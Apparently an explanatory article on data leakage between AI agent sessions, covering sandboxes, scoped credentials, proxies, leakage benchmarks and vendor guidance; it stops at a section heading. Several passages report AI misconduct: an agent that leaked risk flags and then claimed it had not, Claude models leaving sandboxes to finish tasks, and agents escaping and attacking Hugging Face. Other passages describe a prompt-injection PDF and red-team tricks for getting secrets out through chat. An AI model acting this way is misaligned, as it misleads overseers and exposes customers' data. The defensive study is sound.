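# Sandboxing, scoped API permissions and runtime monitoring against data leakage between AI agent sessions

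## How data passes from one agent session to another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. The model writes a request with arguments, known as a tool call, such as a lookup of order 4471. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request against a database or a mail server and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop continues until the task is done or a limit stops it. One such run, for one user or one task, is a session.

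A single deployment may serve thousands of customers, and one person may use the same agent for office work and for a medical appointment. Cross-session leakage occurs when data from one session reaches another session, user or outsider not entitled to it. Security guidance commonly recommends three countermeasures. Operators can run the agent's code in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. They can give the agent narrow permissions on APIs, the interfaces through which it uses other programs. They can also monitor its sequences of tool calls for anomalies while it runs.

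Data usually passes from one agent session to another through persistent state, meaning anything that outlives a session and that a later session can read, such as memory entries, files, caches and credentials. Leaks are most serious on services with several tenants (customers whose data must be kept separate from each other's).

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of an agent in a way that makes the connection easy to see:

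$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The agent samples its next action $a_t$ from the output of the model $f$, given the user's prompt $p$, the record $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ of actions and results so far in the task, and the memory $M_t$, which persists across tasks and sessions. Each action changes the environment (databases, inboxes, shopping carts) and returns an observation from it. Only the prompt and the record belong to a single session, so even when the harness works as designed, one customer's data can enter another customer's session either through memory or through something a tool reads. A faulty harness can also load the wrong customer's state.

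### When a flow counts as a leak

Whether a flow is a leak depends on who may receive what. Siu and colleagues record this in a permission graph $G = (S, R)$. The set $S$ holds every source of information, including users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself, and $R$ holds the ordered pairs between which information may pass. Suppose a tool call carries an argument $x$ to a set of destinations $\mathbf{s}'$. A function $\mathcal{L}$ returns the set of sources from which $x$ came. Data isolation then requires

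$$\forall s \in \mathcal{L}(x),\ \forall s' \in \mathbf{s}' : (s, s') \in R.$$

One missing pair is enough for a violation. If an agent writes a message to customer B that combines B's delivery date with customer A's address, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ contains both customers, and the message is a violation even though B has a right to the date. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that stores User A's grocery budget in one session and mentions it to User B in another.

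The condition does not refer to an attacker or to anyone's intentions. Data isolation can fail even when the framework's three other properties hold: the task is authorised, each action serves the task, and the agent takes instructions only from authenticated sources. For example, B logs in and asks a reasonable question, and the agent gives an on-topic answer that includes A's budget.

The definition is difficult to apply in practice for two reasons. First, an operator has to decide how finely to draw $R$. If its entries are whole users, a person's medical session can leak into their work session without any violation, because the pair (A, A) is surely permitted. To catch that leak, the operator has to enter sessions or individual items as separate sources. Second, Siu and colleagues present $\mathcal{L}$ as an oracle, a specification of the information a defence would need, and don't claim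 that anyone can compute it perfectly. For example, a model may read "budget: 60 dollars" and write "you'll probably prefer the cheaper cuts", which passes on information that a search for the original string won't find.

By this definition, a violation between sessions requires at least two sessions, one that leaves data behind and one that picks it up. Benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks, so nothing from the earlier task remains in that context for the later one to repeat. The benchmark will therefore report no leak of this kind, however badly the deployed product separates its customers. Siu and colleagues call such violations invisible to current evaluation for this reason.

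### One support agent, two customers

For example, a retailer's support agent might help customer A, who has a damaged laptop and gives a new home address, and later help customer B, whose parcel is late. Both sessions use the same agent memory store, the same credential for the customer database, and the same pool of worker machines to run the agent's code. This setup is common and cheap, but it lets A's data reach B's session in at least five ways.

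**Misassigned session state.** The harness stores working data, called session state, for each conversation and must match it to the right customer. GCVE's *Agno session state overwrites between different sessions/users* (2025) records a flaw (CVE-2025-64168) that sometimes caused mismatches in Agno, a framework for building and running agents. In versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.2.2, when an application passed session state to an agent under heavy load, Agno could attach the state to another session and save it there. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the flaw as a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of operations that run at the same time.

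According to *CVE-2025-64168*, an analysis by the security vendor SentinelOne, the leak could occur in the short gap between Agno assigning the state to a run and saving it. If A's and B's runs interleaved in that gap, Agno could save A's state under B's session key. The next time B wrote, the harness would load A's address and order history as B's own.

GCVE gives the flaw a severity of 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a high attack complexity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but its entry dates from 31 October 2025, the day of publication. Records of exploitation would also miss accidental leaks, since two customers who happened to write at the same busy moment could set off the race without knowing it. Telling the model to keep secrets would not have helped, because A's data would have arrived labelled as B's. A sandbox around the agent's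 code probably wouldn't have helped either, because Agno mixed up the sessions in the harness. The maintainers fixed the fault in version 2.2.2.

**Shared memory.** Suppose that after A's session the agent saves a note that A has a new address following a separation and wants parcels left with the neighbour. B then asks about a missed delivery, and the harness searches the memory store for relevant notes. It returns A's note as a good match, and the model reads it alongside B's question. This happens without any component malfunctioning, because the retailer never restricted whose notes the search covers.

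**Leftover files.** To work out A's refund, the agent exports A's orders to a spreadsheet in a temporary folder on a worker machine. The file stays there after the session ends. When B's session later runs on the same machine, the agent lists the temporary folder to find a photograph B uploaded and opens A's spreadsheet instead.

**Over-broad credentials.** B swaps two digits in an order number and enters A's by mistake. The agent's database credential gives access to every customer's record, so the lookup succeeds and the agent reads out A's order. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy because it has more authority than the person it acts for and uses that authority on the person's behalf. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, $R$ contains the pair (agent, target) but not (user, target). Their example is an employee who asks an agent for all salaries and gets them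 because the agent's account can open the personnel database. This kind of leak doesn't require an earlier session, so A could be a customer who has never spoken to the agent.

**A service that two sandboxes share.** Suppose the retailer now gives every session a fresh sandbox with its own files. Code in each sandbox can connect only to addresses on an allowlist. The allowlists for A's and B's sessions both include an internal server that stores software packages and accepts uploads as well as downloads. A script in A's session uploads a bundle of debugging data that contains A's records, and a script in B's session can then download it. The records can leak this way even though each sandbox enforces its own rules correctly, because the server is outside both sandboxes.

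All of this can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads and then follows as if its user had given them. For example, an attacker who opens an account with the retailer could attach a PDF complaint containing a line that tells the agent to look up last week's most expensive orders and include the delivery addresses in its reply. The database credential permits the lookup, and the reply goes to the attacker, who is the logged-in user.

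Siu and colleagues define the indirect form of the attack as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. A recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F is not an attack, even though the agent follows it, because doing so serves the user's task. The distinction matters for any monitor that tries to block suspicious text, since a lot of harmless text in a support agent's inbox also consists of instructions.

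### How often agents disclose too much

Most of these paths end with someone else's data in the model's context, and the model either includes it in a message or leaves it out. Two groups measured something close to that last step in 2026.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the AgentCIScope benchmark around contextual integrity, the idea that whether information is shared properly depends on the norms of the setting it belongs to. The benchmark has 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and a calendar. Each task has a hidden contract that lists facts the agent will probably read while doing the task and people who must not receive them. The contracts list 2,771 protected facts in total. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email a hiring manager about where each candidate stands, and the files include a background-check note about a candidate's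 misdemeanour from 2017. The manager may know the candidate's interview stage and qualifications but must not receive the note, which GPT-6 Astra sent when running in OpenAI's agent framework.

The researchers tested 12 agents, each pairing a model with an agent framework, and ran every task five times per agent, for a total of 56,160 runs. A second model judged the results, and its verdicts on a sample of 50 tasks agreed with a human annotator's 92% of the time. A task counts as leaked if at least one protected fact reached a prohibited recipient.

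| Model and framework | Tasks leaked in first run | Tasks leaked in at least one of five runs | Tasks clean at first that leaked later (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% | 82% |
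| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% | 67% |

Guo and colleagues report that repeating tasks adds 4 to 19 percentage points to the leak rate. That range understates the problem for the agents that leaked most, because almost all their tasks had already leaked on the first run. Of the tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash handled without a leak the first time, about two thirds leaked in one of the next four runs. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence that a retailer's agent will not leak data when it answers the same kind of question every day.

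All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks on the first run, so the leaks were not due to a lack of competence. The framework also affected the leak rate, with Claude Opus 5 leaking on 32.5% of tasks in one framework and 43.6% in another. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences, which is discouraging for a support agent whose notes are mostly personal preferences.

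These percentages don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only the tasks on which a trial agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenClaw framework, leaked. They also had a model reword the instructions to invite oversharing, for instance by asking for the source's exact wording, but never by asking for the protected fact itself. The comparisons between agents are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, though a test made from one model's failures may be harder on models that resemble it.

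A joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on more routine work. Its 12 multi-step tasks included refunds, technical support and flight booking, and none involved an attacker. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times on each of three unnamed models, for 360 runs per institute. The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, some for correctness and some for safe handling of data.

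Between 16.7% and 58.3% of the runs in Singapore met every criterion, depending on the model and the group of tasks, compared with between 15.0% and 35.0% in Korea. These figures are low partly because one miss fails the whole run; the models met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria. But the whole-run figures matter more for leaks, because one miss can be enough to expose data. On the tasks that Singapore designed, the best model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's software and 35.0% on Korea's, so a figure from a single test setup should have wide error bars.

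In one task, which closely resembles the retailer's case, a customer asks about a late laptop and presses for the supplier's name and price, which the agent may not disclose. On Singapore's software, two of the three models handled the order correctly in every run but never met all the safety criteria. The third met all the safety criteria every time but scored slightly lower on correctness. In a refund task, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not share the customer's internal risk flags, then included them in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent sent, not by what it appeared to understand. A monitor that reads only the agent's account of its work could miss this kind of leak.

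Both studies measure disclosure in general. The researchers plant sensitive data in the applications beforehand, and the agent finds it and sends it to the wrong person within a single session. AgentCIScope's five runs repeat one task rather than serving five customers in a row. The closest case to leakage between customers is a Korean task in which agents wrote public help articles from old support records and exposed customer information they should have anonymised.

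For the retailer, the studies are relevant to what happens once A's note is already in B's session. They suggest that the model's discretion is a poor last barrier, but applying them here takes some extrapolation, because the agents tested had a good reason to open the files they leaked from. A model might drop a stranger's address from B's conversation because it looks out of place, or use it if the harness has mislabelled it and it looks natural. Neither study shows which would happen, and neither tests a defence.

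### Who recommends the three countermeasures

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop the most advanced models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026. The brief's list for deployers, the companies that put an agent in front of users, includes "sandboxing agent execution environments, applying least-privilege access controls, monitoring for anomalous behavior". Least privilege means that the agent gets only the access its work requires. The list also includes checks on inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, audit logs for investigating incidents.

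The Forum's brief describes the whole list as established and deterministic practice. That fits a sandbox, which either permits or refuses a connection, but it fits anomaly detection less well because a detector has to estimate what is normal and will sometimes be wrong. Elsewhere, the Forum does separate fixed limits from probabilistic tools such as classifiers, and it advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still immature. It also lists behavioural monitoring as an open problem, because existing methods are based on the assumption that people initiate the actions and may not cope with long workflows spread over several agents.

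The Forum repeats a rule of thumb, known as the lethal trifecta, that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed mitigation is never to allow an agent all three at once. That is sensible against an outsider who wants to steal data, but it does little to stop a leak between customers A and B. Such a leak needs no untrusted content, and it happens through the agent's reply to a logged-in customer, which the retailer can't switch off.

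OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security published in August, covers the same measures in more detail. OpenAI warns that a harness alone doesn't provide isolation. Controls on files, processes and the network have to come from the execution environment, partly to keep one workload from affecting its neighbours. OpenAI also recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task and one recipient system, with a separate check at the system that the action affects. An agent can hold a valid credential and still not be authorised to use it for a particular action; OpenAI's example is an invoice agent that decides on its own to renew a subscription. For monitoring, OpenAI asks operators to record at least who started the work, which agent did it, each tool action and its destination, the approvals and the result.

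Neither organisation gives figures for how much leakage these measures prevent, and both sell the models in question. Neither was writing mainly about leakage between sessions. The closest either comes is an entry in OpenAI's table of failures to test for, which covers harmful influence that persists across tasks or users. OpenAI's remedy is to isolate and review persistent context. That depends on how the operator stores memory, and none of the three countermeasures provides it alone. Where a provider runs the agent platform, OpenAI makes that provider largely responsible for keeping tenants apart, while the customer still decides which data the agent may reach. The monitoring records need the same care as the memory store, since they would also hold A's and B's details together. OpenAI advises operators to minimise or redact sensitive content in them.

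## Isolating the code that each session runs

In the retailer example, customer A's spreadsheet reached customer B's session because nothing cleared the shared worker machine between sessions. A sandbox can prevent this if it isolates the code inside it from the rest of the machine and is deleted when the session ends. Isolation alone isn't enough, because a retailer that runs every customer's code in one very strong virtual machine can still leak one customer's spreadsheet to another. Even a fairly weak sandbox mostly prevents this if each session gets its own and it is deleted afterwards, at least until somebody attacks the boundary.

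### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

A sandbox runs on a machine called its host. The kernel, the core of the host's operating system, controls files, processes and network connections, and programs access these through requests called system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles system calls from the code inside.

An operating-system process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program, but the host's kernel refuses some of its requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the machine, and seccomp filters its system calls. These tools start quickly, but the code still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a bug in any permitted call may let it escape. The gVisor project, which makes a different kind of sandbox, describes such code as one system call away from compromising the host. The rules also have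 to fit each program, and a program that depends on a very broad system call can be hard or impossible to confine safely.

A container packages a program with its own files and libraries and gives it a separate view of the machine. It resembles a separate computer more than a process sandbox does, but both use the host's kernel. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on cloud virtual machines, points out that a single kernel vulnerability can therefore compromise every tenant on the same server.

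gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements the Linux system calls in the language Go. When code in the sandbox asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. The Sentry does make some system calls of its own, from a restricted list, and a companion process called the Gofer handles access to files. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The price is compatibility, since a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor hasn't rebuilt.

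A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the machine from the host. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents a stripped-down virtual machine, called a microVM, that Amazon uses to run many customers' code on shared servers.

| Sandbox | Kernel that serves the code | What the code still shares with the host |
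|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The kernel, plus any files and connections the rules leave open |
| Container | The host's | The kernel and any mounted folders |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, running as a program | A short list of system calls (made by the Sentry), mounted files, the processor |
| Virtual machine | Its own guest kernel | The hypervisor and virtual devices, mounted folders, the processor |

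It isn't obvious whether gVisor or a virtual machine isolates code better. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer, because the code that imitates devices for a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call and just as exploitable. gVisor's developers have an obvious interest in making that argument, but it's reasonable.

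Process sandboxes are less disputed. Wang and Zheng (2026) built one, Sandlock, for developers' own machines, but still recommend a microVM where mutually hostile customers share hardware. Their recommendation carries some weight because Wang works for the company behind Sandlock.

None of these boundaries fully stops side channels, in which code infers another program's data from effects such as timing on a shared processor. gVisor relies on the hardware and the host's kernel to defend against them. It also doesn't protect programs in the same sandbox from each other, so the project advises operators to run different customers' work in different sandboxes.

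The choice of kernel matters mainly when the code inside the sandbox is hostile, for example because a prompt injection has taken over the agent. It makes little difference in the spreadsheet case, where any of the four sandboxes could have kept A's folder hidden from B.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose the retailer now runs A's refund calculation in a separate sandbox. The harness creates the environment, mounts the required files, runs the code, copies out the result and destroys the environment. A's data can leak at every stage.

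Starting a sandbox from nothing is slow, so many services restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running system's memory and sometimes its disk. If the operator took the snapshot after a customer used the sandbox, it could contain that customer's data. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) start a clean sandbox, load common software packages into it, save its state and clone later sandboxes from that copy. They take the snapshot before any customer uses the sandbox, so it can't contain A's orders.

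*DeltaBox* (2026) describes a different kind of snapshot, which captures an agent's processes mid-session while the agent waits for the model's reply. The agent can then return to an earlier point in its work. If the retailer started B's session from a snapshot of A's, B's sandbox would begin with A's orders already in memory.

The way a provider stores snapshots can also leak data. *SnapShare* (Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of the non-empty content in the snapshots of 17 test programs matched common infrastructure such as the operating system. Keeping one copy of identical content for all customers would save space, but an attacker could then put guessed content in their own snapshot and measure how quickly it loads. A fast load suggests that another customer on the same server already has that content. AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs,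 avoids this by sharing nothing between different customers' snapshots.

Kondrashov and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system compares each 4-kilobyte page of a snapshot with reference pages the provider has approved, and shares the page only if it fully matches one of them. All other pages stay private to the tenant, even if another tenant has identical ones. This used 39% less storage than keeping tenants fully apart, and came within 6% of sharing everything. The protection depends on which pages the provider approves, because the system reveals by design that a tenant uses approved content.

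Mounting makes a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox. If the harness mounts the retailer's whole upload folder when B needs only one photograph from it, the code in B's session can also read A's uploads, whether the sandbox is a container or a virtual machine. A narrower mount can also fail if the permitted folder contains a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to somewhere outside it. The harness has to follow the link to its real destination before checking whether the path is allowed.

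The code creates temporary files, background processes and perhaps browser cookies as it runs. Sivaraman and colleagues handle files with a copy-on-write layer. Every sandbox reads from the same read-only image but writes to a private layer in its own memory, which disappears when the sandbox does. A's spreadsheet would have been deleted with that layer. Exporting files needs more care, because the refund letter has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and if the harness copies out the entire working folder instead of just the letter, the spreadsheet leaves too. After that, the spreadsheet's safety depends on how the retailer stores files.

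Destroying the sandbox is the easiest step to skip, and operators often keep a used one running, or "warm", so that the next request doesn't have to wait. Readie keeps sandboxes warm for a limited time and sends requests with the same session ID back to the same one, where they can reuse variables from earlier code. This is useful within A's session, but it makes the session ID part of the security boundary. If a harness attached A's ID to B's request, much as Agno attached A's state to B's session, B's request would run in A's sandbox.

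*TrEnv-X* (2025) goes further and converts a used sandbox for a different program. It closes the old network connections, and the paper reports that no memory or files from the previous program carry over. Some network settings do carry over, although the tested programs hadn't changed them. Agents that share one browser may also share its cookies, which can include a customer's login, and the paper lists this as an unsolved problem.

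*Nanvix* (2026), an experimental operating system, deletes each program's virtual machine when the program finishes. This is simpler than cleaning a sandbox, which requires the operator to know every place where data might remain. The operator still has to delete checkpoints and exported files separately.

### One container for each user was too coarse

Giving each user a separate container may not be enough to isolate sessions. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which runs code and works on uploaded files. But when a user opened a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else had configured, its code ran in the same container. *ChatGPT*, an early 2024 report on the security research blog Embrace The Red, showed that a user who uploaded a personal finance file in an ordinary chat and then opened a stranger's GPT gave that GPT access to the file. A malicious GPT could steal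 or overwrite it.

Data also leaked in the other direction. When a private GPT used Code Interpreter, the system copied its creator's reference documents into the shared container, where the user's other GPTs could open them. The researcher had reported the problem to OpenAI the previous November and published after more than 90 days without a fix. OpenAI fixed it in May 2024.

No file crossed from one user's container to another's, so a test with two customers would have passed. The operator had isolated each user when it needed to isolate each session. This is the mistake, described earlier, of treating whole users as the entries in a permission graph. The researcher recommended a separate container for every GPT session.

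### Three designs and one list of controls

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes sandboxes for three products whose users have different needs. Claude.ai is a chat service that can run code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code is a programming agent that works on the user's own machine. Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop.

| Product | Boundary | Files the code can reach | What outlives the session |
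|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | gVisor container on a server | The session's own temporary files | Nothing in the sandbox's file system |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox (Seatbelt or bubblewrap) | Reads allowed; writes only in the workspace | The workspace and the rest of the user's machine |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | The chosen workspace and the `.claude` folder | Both mounted folders |

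Claude.ai is closest to the retailer's case, and Anthropic says the design is partly meant to protect tenants from one another. The file system lasts for only one session, so a later customer can't find a temporary folder left by an earlier one. The drawback is that Claude can't use the user's own files in place or keep a workspace between sessions.

That restriction wouldn't work for Claude Code, since a programming agent has to edit real projects. At first it could read files freely but asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets the agent write within the workspace and denies network access by default. The sandbox's rules also apply to any programs that the agent's commands start.

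*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that permission prompts fell by 84% with the sandbox in the company's internal use, a figure Anthropic repeats in 2026. This drop is evidence that the sandbox is convenient. People who see fewer prompts may read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic gives no figure for that, or for how much data the sandbox kept from leaking.

Convenience matters because many people don't use a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of programming agents and found that fewer than 40% used one. He recruited them from his professional network, a start-up community and his university, and treats the result as an informal signal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

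Most Cowork users can't judge a command-line instruction, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on their approval. Cowork's virtual machine has its own kernel, files and list of processes, and credentials stay on the host. Users and administrators can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only mode is the most useful for preventing leaks between sessions, because the agent can't leave notes in the folder for the next session to find. The mode without deletion protects the user's work from accidental deletion, but data can still accumulate in the folder.

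Anthropic originally put the whole agent inside Cowork's virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some needed to connect to programs on the host. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems right for commands the agent runs in the machine, but the machine no longer isolates the agent's context or limits what local tool servers can reach.

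NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, treats three controls as mandatory in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The operator must restrict outgoing network traffic, block writes outside the workspace, and block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including in the workspace. The operating system should enforce these rules, because a harness can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor or control what the command's child processes do afterwards.

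NVIDIA's recommended controls are:

- blocking reads outside the workspace;
- sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts;
- giving the sandbox a separate kernel;
- asking for approval every time an action breaks the isolation rules, instead of remembering one approval;
- supplying secrets without exposing them to the agent;
- managing the sandbox's life cycle so that code, intellectual property and secrets don't build up in it.

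By this standard, Claude Code's process sandbox meets the mandatory rule on writes, but its default falls short of the recommendation on reads. If a consultant uses it for two clients, an agent working for the second could open the first client's files unless the consultant configures narrower paths. Cowork hides everything outside the mounted folders.

NVIDIA's list covers programming agents on a developer's machine, where the main danger is an outsider's prompt injection, so it recommends life-cycle control but doesn't require it. A retailer with thousands of customers should probably make life-cycle control mandatory. Otherwise an agent could follow all three mandatory rules and still leave A's spreadsheet in a workspace that B's session uses next.

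The rule on configuration files addresses a kind of flaw that Claude Code once had. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project containing an attacker's settings file. The file defined a hook, a command that runs automatically when a certain event occurs. Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran first. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading or running a project's configuration.

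That fix alone doesn't cover a folder the user already trusts. If an attacker could get an agent to add a hook there during one session, the hook might run at the start of the next. NVIDIA warns that hooks often run outside the sandbox, so it recommends that only the user edit these files and that agents be unable to change them even with the user's approval.

Anthropic says that the standard components (the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp) held up across these products, while the parts it wrote itself, including a network filter, failed. This is one company's experience, and some failures may have gone unnoticed, but it suggests that an operator who already uses gVisor would gain more from reviewing mounts and start-up code than from a stronger kernel boundary. Agents do still escape, though. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and Prasakis cites the OpenAI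 agents that escaped theirs and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Start-up time and overhead

Operators reuse sandboxes mainly to save the time needed to create new ones. Two papers measured that time for several kinds of sandbox on the same hardware.

| Environment | *Nanvix*: median time to answer a first request | *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025): start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | Not measured |
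| Docker container | Not measured | 570 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 680 ms |
| Firecracker, starting Linux afresh | 1,055 ms | 2,400 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | Not measured |

The columns measure different things and shouldn't be compared. The figures in *Nanvix* run from sending a web request to receiving the answer, which includes setting up the network and starting a small program. Both papers also promote rival systems. A 2020 summary of the Firecracker paper gives a boot time of only about 100 ms and a memory overhead of about 3 MB for each microVM, so much of the one-second start in *Nanvix* was probably spent on work other than the boot itself. In both papers, gVisor still starts much faster than a virtual machine booted from scratch, but a virtual machine restored from a snapshot starts faster than gVisor. Medians also hide some slow starts. In *Nanvix*, the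 slowest 1% of gVisor starts took about 1.2 seconds or more.

A process sandbox adds much less delay than a container. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 ms of added start-up time for Sandlock on a workstation, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. The difference matters for a programming agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but it would matter little for a support agent that needs one sandbox per conversation.

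The software that the code needs can take far longer to load than the sandbox itself. In one test, Sivaraman and colleagues started a container whose image wasn't yet on the machine and loaded three common data-analysis packages. It took 17.4 seconds, of which downloading and unpacking the layer with those packages took 15.0. They model start-up from a snapshot $c$ for a request $r$ as

$$T(r,c) = t_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha S(c) + \sum_{p \in D_r \setminus D_c} t_p$$

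Here $S(c)$ is the snapshot's size in megabytes, and the sum adds the loading time $t_p$ of every package that the request needs and the snapshot lacks. From 50 snapshots, all restored in gVisor sandboxes, they estimated $t_{\mathrm{base}}$ at 0.32 seconds and $\alpha$ at 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. A 100 MB snapshot would therefore take about 0.63 seconds to restore. Loading missing packages can take much longer. In one of their examples, a small snapshot restored in 0.44 seconds, but loading PyTorch, a machine-learning library, from disk then took another 14.8 seconds.

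Readie keeps a few dozen snapshots with different packages and chooses the fastest one for each request. Over 1,535 test requests, the average start-up time, calculated from the paper's totals, was about 17 seconds when the sandbox installed packages on demand, 4.9 seconds with one large shared image and 0.8 seconds with Readie's 33 snapshots. The requests were for data science, which needs unusually heavy packages, and Readie's average rose to 1.9 seconds on requests that a different agent had generated separately. For the retailer, this weakens the case for reusing A's sandbox, because a clean snapshot saves most of the same time and contains no customer's orders.

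Overhead after start-up is small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running in gVisor, reports 2 to 5 ms of extra delay for each new network connection and 20% to 40% more overhead on sequential file reads. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. The slower reads would matter more for an agent that searches large collections of files.

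### Data that the sandbox doesn't hold

A sandbox confines code, but much of an agent's data is held outside it. In designs like Readie, the harness runs outside the sandbox, sends code in and gets results back. If the code prints A's address, the harness adds it to the model's context, which is the text the model reads. Destroying the sandbox afterwards deletes the spreadsheet but leaves the address in the context. If the agent then saves the address in a note about A, B's session may find it in the memory store.

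Connected accounts pose the same problem, because sandboxing the code doesn't limit what the agent's credential can fetch. A fresh sandbox for each session reliably closes only one of the five routes from A to B in the retailer example, the one through leftover files. Running a separate copy of the harness for each session would probably also have prevented the Agno mix-up, but it wouldn't restrict a shared memory store, an over-broad credential or a package server that two sandboxes can both reach.

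NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of tests in which the company's red team ran into this limit. Most of the agents tested were connected to chat. Several held credentials for individual users but answered any authorised person on the internal network. Where network controls stopped the testers from sending secrets out directly, the testers could often get the agent to read the secrets from its environment and type them into the chat. The sandbox had to leave the chat open because the agent used it to communicate with users.

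## Controlling network traffic and shared services

Code in a sandbox can still send data out if the sandbox has a network connection, and most agents need one. The retailer's refund script, for example, might fetch delivery prices from a courier and download a spreadsheet library from a package server. Operators usually route this outgoing traffic (egress) through a proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on.

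### How an egress proxy handles a request

When the script in customer A's session requests a delivery price from the courier's server, the proxy has to intercept the request. A malicious script would bypass the proxy if it could, so the operator blocks all direct connections from the sandbox in the host's network settings, where the script can't change them.

The proxy then looks up the courier's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It should do this itself, so that the code in the sandbox doesn't need DNS access and can't pass off some other address as the courier's. It should look up only names that the operator permits, because a lookup sends the name to outside servers.

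After the lookup, the proxy checks the address and any credential attached to the request. It checks the credential because one server can hold accounts for many customers. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the server's name but not the credential or the content. To check those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate (a file used to prove a server's identity) to the code inside the sandbox and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination server.

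Certificates are easy to mishandle. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product that runs code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that agents could exploit certificate checks to send data past the allowlist.

The proxy forwards the request if it passes and blocks it otherwise. The courier's server may redirect the script to a different address. The proxy has to repeat all its checks on that address, or an attacker could use a redirect from any approved site to reach an unapproved one.

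The operator also needs a rule for destinations that nobody has thought about. Under default-deny, the proxy refuses every destination that isn't on the operator's allowlist. An empty allowlist cuts the sandbox off completely, and each entry opens a route that data can take. A list of forbidden sites is much weaker, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

In January 2026, ChatGPT's code runtime, the container in which it runs programs for a user, denied network access by default, with a few exceptions. Ordinary web requests from code failed when the programmer Simon Willison tested them. Willison (2026) reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* that package managers, the tools that install software libraries, could still fetch packages through internal servers. A separate function could download files from some public addresses.

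### Filtering by destination and by content

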